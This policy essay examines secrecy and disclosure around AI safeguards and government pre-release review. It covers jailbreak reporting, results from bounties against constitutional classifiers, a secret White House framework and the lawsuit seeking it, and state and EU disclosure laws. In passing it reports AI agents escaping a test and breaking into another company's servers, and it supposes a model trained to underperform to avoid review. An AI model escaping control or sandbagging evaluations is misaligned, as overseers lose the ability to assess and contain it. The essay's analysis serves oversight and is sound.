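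A mitigation plan goes out of date as safeguards change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. A plan written in June would therefore be partly obsolete by autumn. Publishing it then would be less informative than in June but also less dangerous, except for any weaknesses that the newer safeguards share.

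### Private reporting and partial fixes

Software companies have a standard compromise between secrecy and openness, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible. The company gets time to fix it, often a few months, and then the researcher or the company publishes the details. Users learn from them why they should install the fix, and the details help other companies look for the same flaw. The deadline also pressures a company that would rather do nothing.

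Evidence from software security suggests that the private stage is worth having. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, found that attacks spread faster and further when software flaws were disclosed in full than when disclosure was more limited, and that the risk of a first attack was higher. Many people have to patch such software themselves, so the effect may be smaller for a hosted AI model, which the developer can fix for everyone at once.

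Private reporting works well enough for jailbreaks. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. But it is often unclear when a jailbreak has been fixed. A software patch usually removes a flaw from the new version, while retraining a classifier only makes a jailbreak work less often. By Anthropic's count, the new Fable 5 classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but not all, so a full description might still be of some use to an attacker.

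In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic allows for techniques that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Such a jailbreak could stay secret for years if publication has to wait for a fix, but publishing it by a set deadline could give attackers a working method. In its post on the scale, Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks but sets no date for publishing them.

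Secrecy also lowers a jailbreak's rating on the scale, since a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. A leak could therefore raise the rating even if the model hasn't changed. A reviewer who sees only the rating can't tell how much a low score is due to the safeguards and how much to secrecy.

A jailbreak's rating can also fall. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate zero. It may be better for a developer to publish a jailbreak once it gives attackers nothing they can't easily get elsewhere than to wait for a complete fix.

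Keeping reports private also leaves the developer to judge its own product. In SecurityWeek, Eduard Kovacs covered a dispute over a researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the outputs.

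### What happened when Anthropic published a design

The best evidence on openness comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content, uses an AI model to generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. It published this design in February 2025.

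Anthropic had already offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get ten forbidden questions answered, and that nobody succeeded. The research paper of the same name, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too high because they calibrated it on participants' own reports of their hours. The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

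On the day of the announcement, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, but none did so in the first five days.

The two tests don't show whether publishing the design helped participants, because the second test had fewer questions and more participants, and may have used a different version of the classifiers. Anthropic also points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough and the company made no repairs during the week.

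*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later, more informative tests by outsiders whom Anthropic invited. A weakness counted as serious if it got more than five of eight questions answered at least half as fully as an unprotected model would answer them. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design in 695,000 queries, and two in 226,000 queries in a new design that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it.

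That is about half as many per query, but the numbers are small. If the two designs were equally weak and the queries were independent, the new one would still have two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time. The search times also suggest that the new design is stronger, but this evidence is limited too. Four of the old design's weaknesses worked on every question and took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the new design had one such weakness, which took 100 hours.

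Anthropic then built a version that uses less compute by sending only suspicious conversations to its more compute-intensive classifier. In 569,000 queries, the bounty hunters found five serious weaknesses, none of which worked on every question. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Somebody who knew only the bounty result would have been too optimistic about how secure it was. The footnote is also a good example of how to disclose a weakness, because readers learn that one exists and roughly how hard it was to find, but not how to use it.

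The final version went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system described in 2025. The classifiers have improved on several measures since Anthropic published the original design, and the company published the newer design too, which suggests it didn't consider the first publication a serious mistake. This is decent evidence that a developer can safely publish the general design of a classifier, but it doesn't show that publishing monitoring triggers or the details of unfixed weaknesses would be safe.

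Bug bounties also let a developer get outside criticism without publishing everything. Anthropic has invited researchers to attack classifiers before deploying them, when a discovery can't yet hurt anyone. It also has a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks in released models, partly to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. A developer could report how often its monitoring detected these attacks without revealing what triggered the detection.

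### Commercial secrecy

A developer may also withhold a plan because competitors would read it. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats this concern as largely separate from security. A detail can help a competitor without helping an attacker, or the reverse.

There is a real commercial case for withholding the plan, because good safeguards are expensive. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The final constitutional classifier system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the version that had two serious weaknesses, and it annoys fewer customers than the 2025 version. A rival that could copy such a system would save money and get a better product. If every rival could, developers might invest less in the next improvement.

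But the public benefits when a rival copies a good safeguard, unlike when it copies a good advertising plan. Cunningham and colleagues published the cheaper design in some detail, so at least one leading company decided it could accept the commercial risk. The commercial argument is also much weaker against showing a plan to a government reviewer or an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The AI Security Institute accepts that some safeguard details are commercially sensitive and need not go to everyone involved, but it sees value in outside review and in publishing a redacted version, though what a developer may lawfully redact is a separate question.

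Security and commercial motives for secrecy are sometimes hard to separate. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), said users would not be able to see this safeguard at work. It would make Fable 5 less effective without notice, whereas a cyber classifier hands a blocked request to another model. Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of service, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding it makes it harder to get around, but also protects Anthropic's market position. It also means that a customer caught by mistake would get worse answers and not know why.

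Avoiding embarrassment is another commercial motive, though developers are unlikely to cite it. Publishing a list of known weaknesses could drive customers to a rival that has just as many but hasn't published them. This is an understandable reason not to publish first, but it would mostly disappear if every developer had to publish.

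## Should the rules of the review itself be secret?

Unlike a developer's mitigation plan, the rules of a release review belong to the government, and they affect companies and customers who had no part in writing them. The Trump administration finished its main set of rules, the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, around 1 August 2026. It went through the text with a group of companies but has refused to make it public, first in remarks to reporters and later in response to a lawsuit.

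### What is in the framework and who has seen it

On Monday 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

White House staff went over the final version with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Meta, Google and Nvidia also get the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

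People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest account. A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework excludes open models, and under a separate clause nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30-day government review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who has used them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form.

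Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials may have meant the classified benchmark to supply the missing definitions, but it measures only cyber capabilities, and a model can threaten national security in other ways. The framework may therefore be broader than the order, and even the companies involved may not know whether it is.

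In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in its lawsuit to obtain the text, Protect Democracy interprets the limit on employees' access as applying to the developer's own employees. If that is right, a company would lose much of the use of its newest model for a month, which is a lot to give up to join a voluntary scheme. But Axios doesn't say whose employees it means, and the limit could equally apply to officials, since the order requires protection against insider risks while the government has a model. Seeing the text would probably settle the question.

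### What would publication give away?

The official who announced the framework gave only a brief reason for not releasing it, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The official was arguing that the government doesn't have to publish the framework, and did not suggest that publishing it would do any harm. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the president's order indeed doesn't require the framework's release. The White House declined to comment for that story.

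Most of the reasons for hiding a test prompt don't apply to the rules of the review. Rules contain no working jailbreak, and people are supposed to know them and adjust to them.

Under the leaked definition of a covered model, for example, the government reviews closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks. Knowing this doesn't teach anyone how to make one of them write an exploit. It shows roughly which models officials worry about, but a reader could learn more about that from the developers' system cards.

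It is harder to decide whether an exact threshold should be secret. A developer that knew the score at which a model becomes covered could keep its model just below that score, perhaps by training it to do badly on that kind of task. But only developers have a reason to do this, and the order already lets officials share their assessments with them, so hiding the number from everyone else wouldn't prevent it. A better argument for secrecy may be that foreign governments could learn from the threshold how much hacking skill American officials think the country's defences can withstand.

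Axios describes the threshold as classified, although the order doesn't require that. Protect Democracy avoided this dispute by not asking for the threshold.

There is a stronger case for keeping the names of trusted partners secret than for keeping any of the rules secret. A thief who wanted to use a restricted model such as Mythos 5 could try to steal a partner's login, and a list of partners would show him whose logins to target. But this reason no longer applies once the model goes on general sale. The partners for GPT-5.6 Sol had it to themselves for only 13 days, so their names have had little value to a thief since July. The reason also doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners. If those were public, a hospital could use them to apply, but a thief would still have to find out who had been accepted.

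The security arrangements can be split the same way. It would be reckless to publish the location of the servers that hold an unreleased model, but publishing a requirement to log everyone who uses the model might even deter an insider.

### Favouritism and licensing in all but name

On 9 September, 28 organisations sent President Trump a letter asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the letter. The signatories accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they think it must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and "operational details". "Operational details" is a little too broad, since it could include the location of the servers, but the rest of the request is for rules, not test items.

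The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually wants more. The Next Web points out that the groups disagree about almost everything in technology policy, and that readers should take their positions into account because all are advocates. Their agreement is some evidence that people want to read the framework for its own sake, since publishing it can't serve all of the groups' wider aims.

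The groups' most practical argument is about smaller developers. A company that has seen the framework can plan a launch around it, while one that hasn't may not know whether its next model will need a review. The groups fear that this will entrench the largest laboratories. The effect may be modest for now, because Axios' sources expect many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. But a growing company needs to know the threshold for review before reaching it, and its investors would want to know too.

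Favouritism is a more serious charge, but there is less evidence for it. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political interests. The group worries that such donations could affect how officials treat AI companies, but its request doesn't identify any developer or trusted partner that got better treatment in return for money.

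The exclusion of open models shows how secrecy can feed this kind of suspicion. Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open-source AI, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before. The timing doesn't show that he influenced the text. An ordinary explanation is that restricting access to a model makes little sense once anybody can download it. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, which is a reason to review it beforehand. The administration may have a good answer to that, but outsiders haven't heard it.

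Conner complains that the framework is voluntary in name only. The lawyers writing for Mondaq partly agree, and add that declining to take part could damage a company's reputation.

Outsiders have a weaker claim to read the framework if developers can safely decline to take part, because it is then something like a contract. If developers can't, it is a binding rule, and governments normally have to publish those. After Commerce's action against Anthropic in June, few developers would feel entirely free to decline. Even a contract would matter to outsiders here, because the parties decide which customers get a powerful model first.

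Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) adds that courts can't review an action they can't identify, and that a company left off the list can't find out why. It also compares this secrecy with the disclosures that followed an accident in July, when AI agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong and what it would change. METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluation group, published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Yet these evaluators can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

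The comparison with accident reports is a bit unfair, because they cover past events, while the government has to keep its tests useful for future models. Still, officials could say that they test for escape without saying how.

### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and Commerce's export bureau. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, legal authority and companies behind GOLD EAGLE, the name the White House gave in July to the clearinghouse for software flaws.

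The group asked the agencies to expedite its request, and FOIA gives them ten days to decide whether to do so. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The group's lawyer appealed the next day, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026). The export bureau and the Treasury didn't reply in time, and the science office asked her to send the request another way.

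The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. But it had processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13, so it was clearing the backlog quickly. The records it eventually found for all four agencies came to 60 pages.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It proposed an order requiring the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026). It wanted the records quickly partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Protect Democracy argued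 that Congress should see how the clearinghouse worked before deciding whether to renew the Act.

Its other argument for speed was that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials would have applied the hidden rules to several of them before an ordinary lawsuit ended. Justin Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, supported the motion in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026).

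The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The best account of what followed is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site that links to the government's letter. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

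- the text of the framework
- the terms of GOLD EAGLE, as the government had given them to AI companies
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

The narrower list leaves out the developers that take part in the framework, so even a complete victory in court might not produce a full list of them. The messages about trusted partners would still show which developers received those messages.

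ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records and was withholding every page of them.

### The 30 records and the four exemptions

ONCD sent a Vaughn index with its letter. This kind of list, named after the 1973 appeals court decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*, describes each record an agency is withholding and gives the legal reason. Without one, a requester would have to argue about documents without knowing whether they existed.

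| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter includes a claim that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is a big change from August, when an official defended the framework's secrecy by talking about unclassified things. Perhaps the official was speaking loosely, or only some passages are classified. Somebody may also have classified the framework after the requests arrived, which the rules allow under stricter conditions.

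Any of these explanations might satisfy a judge, but the government will have to give one. Judges tend to defer to agencies on what would harm national security, so the national security exemption could be the most effective one, even though the government's position seems to have shifted.

Exemption 3 protects information that some other law requires or allows an agency to withhold. The government relies on the same 2015 Act that supports GOLD EAGLE. That Act shields technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Seven pages of rules written by the government seem unlikely to qualify. The partner lists come slightly closer because companies supplied the names, but a customer's name isn't technical information about a cyber threat or defence.

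Under Exemption 4, an agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it got from outside the government. ONCD says it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This is the most convincing of the four claims, because many companies keep their customer lists private and would be less willing to share them if the government published the names.

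If officials chose the partners from developers' customer lists, as ONCD's explanation suggests, an organisation that wasn't already a customer may have had little chance of being chosen. Working from those lists would fit OpenAI's account in June that it shared names and the government gave feedback. It would also make it somewhat harder for the White House to add its friends, but officials could still strike off people they dislike.

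The messages begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its restricted preview and Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so. One of the 28 records is a letter from Commerce. It may be the 26 June letter to Anthropic, which had an annex of names that has never been made public.

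Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government invokes three privileges under it, which protect communications with the president, deliberations before a decision, and lawyers' advice to their clients.

The draft order fits this exemption well. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. Officials need to be able to raise doubts about a draft without those doubts becoming public. Gizmodo published an earlier text of the order, but it may not be the same draft, and publishing the wording wouldn't reveal the lawyers' discussion.

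The framework fits the deliberative process privilege badly because it appears to be the finished version and several companies have read it. Courts have generally refused to let agencies use that privilege to hide a policy they have adopted and are applying to outsiders. The government may have a stronger claim under the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reports that the administration recently used that privilege to avoid releasing a legal memo on the president's acceptance of a jet from Qatar. A White House official called this "standard procedure" for memos in which cabinet secretaries advise the president. Whether or not that refusal was justified, the privilege exists to protect advice to the president. The AI framework is hard to describe as such advice, because it is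 a set of arrangements between the government and private companies.

The draft order is the only record in the index that the government cites for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If four agencies have no finished legal opinion on either, perhaps nobody wrote one, though the search may have missed it. No record in the index is described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

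### Could the government release part of the framework?

Even if an exemption applies to part of a record, the agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. ONCD says it can't separate anything in any of the 60 pages. In its original request, Protect Democracy asked the agencies to state how much of each withheld document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through the document, which would make such a claim easier to check.

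ONCD's claim may be nearly right for the messages to developers, because a short email listing partners might contain little else. An agency could still black out the partners' names and leave the date, the developer and the model. Those details would show how many approvals each developer received and how long they took, without identifying anyone's customers.

The claim is much harder to believe for the framework. According to Axios, one clause provides that nothing in the document restricts open models after their release. Publishing that clause would presumably reassure developers of open models without harming national security. The same is probably true of the definition of a covered model and the description of who takes part in a review. Officials could black out any classified thresholds or locations of secure sites.

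In principle, the law favours the requester. In an unrelated FOIA case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado summarised the usual approach, in which the judge considers the matter afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and makes the agency justify what it withholds. But no ruling on the 30 records had been reported by early December 2026, and the delay does officials little harm because they can keep applying the framework while the case continues.

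### What judges, inspectors and Congress can see

A judge in a FOIA case can ask to read the withheld records in private. Reading a seven-page document would take a few minutes, and the judge could probably then tell whether parts of it can be separated and released. Protect Democracy's lawyers would not see the text unless the judge ordered its release.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, have a legal right to their own department's records. Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA each have an inspector general, but the Executive Office of the President, which includes ONCD and the science office, does not. Commerce's inspector general could therefore examine the June order against Anthropic quite easily, while nobody has the same right to examine ONCD's dealings with developers.

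Congress can in principle see more than either. The FOIA exemptions don't authorize agencies to withhold anything from it, and members can hear classified evidence in closed sessions. In practice, a committee needs a subpoena to compel an answer, and the majority party controls subpoenas. For most of 2026, the people asking about the framework were Democrats in the minority, who could only write letters. As late as 6 October, two Democratic senators were still asking officials how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

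That will soon change, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a tracker of what lawmakers say they will investigate. Hendrix is also Protect Democracy's witness, but the tracker consists mainly of lawmakers' own words. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Lutnick and the Commerce Department for what he called a "corrupt abuse of power". He was talking about Nvidia, not release reviews, but an inquiry into how Lutnick used his powers might well cover the Anthropic letters.

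National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and document requests on model testing and safety incidents early in 2027. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. These plans are mostly about what companies know, but a committee could also ask a company that attended the August meeting for the framework itself. The company might reply that it had promised confidentiality.

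AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are also preparing many bills. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards developed by NIST. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would require independent experts to evaluate leading models against established standards. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, wants a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

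Any of these bills would base release reviews on a statute that the public could read. Congress would still have to say which standards and findings officials must publish, because an agency with statutory powers can be as secretive as one without them. None of the bills is likely to pass soon. Most would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes mandatory federal restrictions on AI, could veto them.

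The president can't veto a hearing or a subpoena, so oversight is the more realistic prospect. The administration could answer a subpoena with the same claim of presidential privilege it has made in court, and such disputes can take years. Congress could apply pressure more quickly through the information-sharing Act, which it has renewed only for short periods since the Act first lapsed in September 2025. Lawmakers could make the next renewal depend on publication of the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

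## What must developers publish, and what may they redact?

Congress hasn't passed a law on release reviews, but three states and the European Union have laws on what frontier model developers must publish or send to officials. These duties apply whether or not a government has reviewed the model, so in principle the public should learn something about every major release, including those the federal government reviews in private.

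The American laws, from California, New York and Illinois, share most of their wording. They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the enacted text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish two kinds of document.

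One is a "frontier AI framework", which describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its response to serious incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must also follow its own framework and can be fined if it doesn't.

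The other document is a transparency report on each new model, due by the time the developer deploys it. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, but not when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer therefore doesn't owe a report when it gives a model to CAISI for testing. But OpenAI probably owed its report on GPT-5.6 Sol when it began the restricted preview with 20 trusted partners, 13 days before the general release. It published a shorter system card at that point.

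SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report for a "substantially modified version" of a model. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July, the main change it described was a new classifier. A classifier is separate from the model it protects, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that the model hadn't changed and didn't need a new report. If that's right, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish anything about the repair that ended the suspension.

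The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight
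- evaded the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, this doesn't cover a person who asks a model for attack code and runs it himself. But US officials seem to have feared something close to that from Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results on human-directed hacking, though SB 53 may not require them to.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law covers. Anthropic's argument in June that weaker AI models could find the same flaws wouldn't trigger this exclusion, but the flaws' presence in public catalogues might.

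### Redacting and leaving out

When a developer publishes either document, it may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for redacting allows. It must also keep the redacted information for five years.

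SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a right to read the redacted text. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes a non-compliant document, for up to $1 million per violation, and could presumably demand the full text during the lawsuit. But before suing, the attorney general would need a reason to suspect the developer, and can see only the redacted document that the public sees.

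An employee may be the most likely source of that suspicion. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who, with reasonable cause to believe a violation happened, report it to the attorney general. A safety engineer who knew that a developer had cited "public safety" to redact an embarrassing score could use this protection.

The redaction rules apply only to material a developer redacts, and a developer can often leave material out instead. The transparency report need only contain summaries, so a developer can describe a test without mentioning the prompts. It then has no redacted material to mark, explain or keep for five years, and so has fewer duties than a developer that writes a detailed report and redacts half of it.

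Legislators considered stronger rules than they enacted. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of the bill that required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of a requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

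### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's law. A developer must publish the same two documents, may redact them on the same grounds, and must likewise explain each redaction and keep the information for five years. New York requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. A New York court might therefore be less willing to accept a vague framework.

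The amendment removed two provisions that would have helped outsiders check a redaction. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 bill, describes a duty to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure. Nobody can repeat a safeguard test exactly without its prompts, so a developer would have had to keep them for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, even if it never published them.

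The *Guide to the RAISE Act* adds that the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have read the unredacted safety protocol on request. The amended text has neither provision. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

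New York could restore some of this without a new law. The existing law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including further requirements to report or publish. One example in the law is sending frameworks to the office, but it doesn't specify whether the office could require an unredacted copy.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The act creates no private right of action, so a researcher who thinks a redaction is unjustified can complain to the state but can't sue the developer under it.

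### The Illinois audits

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. It has the same redaction rule as the California and New York laws, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

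Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises, take no notes and keep it confidential.

The auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, not whether its models are safe, so a developer that perfectly followed a weak framework could pass. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains these duties, including the rule that redactions must be necessary, so the auditor can compare the redacted documents with the originals. Nobody outside the company has a right to do that under the California or New York law.

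If the auditor finds a material deviation, the report must describe and explain it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. So the developer decides what to redact from a report that may criticise its redactions. Each redaction needs one of the usual grounds, which don't include embarrassment, but an auditor bound by confidentiality may be unable to object publicly if the developer interprets those grounds too broadly.

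The act is a little inconsistent about what officials can see. One clause exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report the state holds, but the clauses on sending the report to the state provide only for a redacted copy. Legislators may have expected the attorney general to obtain a full copy during an investigation.

### What European officials receive

In the European Union, officials see much more than the public does. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signing doesn't prove compliance, and companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

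The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets disclosure rules for the companies that sign it. A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also provide a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market, and may redact the report only where national security laws require. The AI Office can let the Model Report arrive up to 15 business days late if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report.

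The Model Report must contain much of what a full mitigation plan would. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe every safeguard and its limitations, report all evaluation results that bear on the risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test, and provide more if the AI Office asks.

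The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside input influenced the decision. Its framework must describe any process by which governments influence such decisions. So if American officials persuaded a company to change or delay a release, and the company then sold the model in Europe, the AI Office should learn of the officials' role. European officials could then have a better record of an American release review than the American public has.

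The national security exception could prevent this. If the US government has classified a test result, an American developer can't lawfully pass it to Brussels. But the exception covers only redactions that a law requires, so an informal White House request to withhold information probably wouldn't qualify.

Under the Code, the AI Office must handle what it receives in line with Article 78 of the AI Act. That article requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep information confidential to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, and public and national security, among other interests. An official may therefore read a jailbreak or a list of weaknesses but may not publish it.

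The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only if, and as far as, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the measure doesn't require the company to mark or justify what it has removed.

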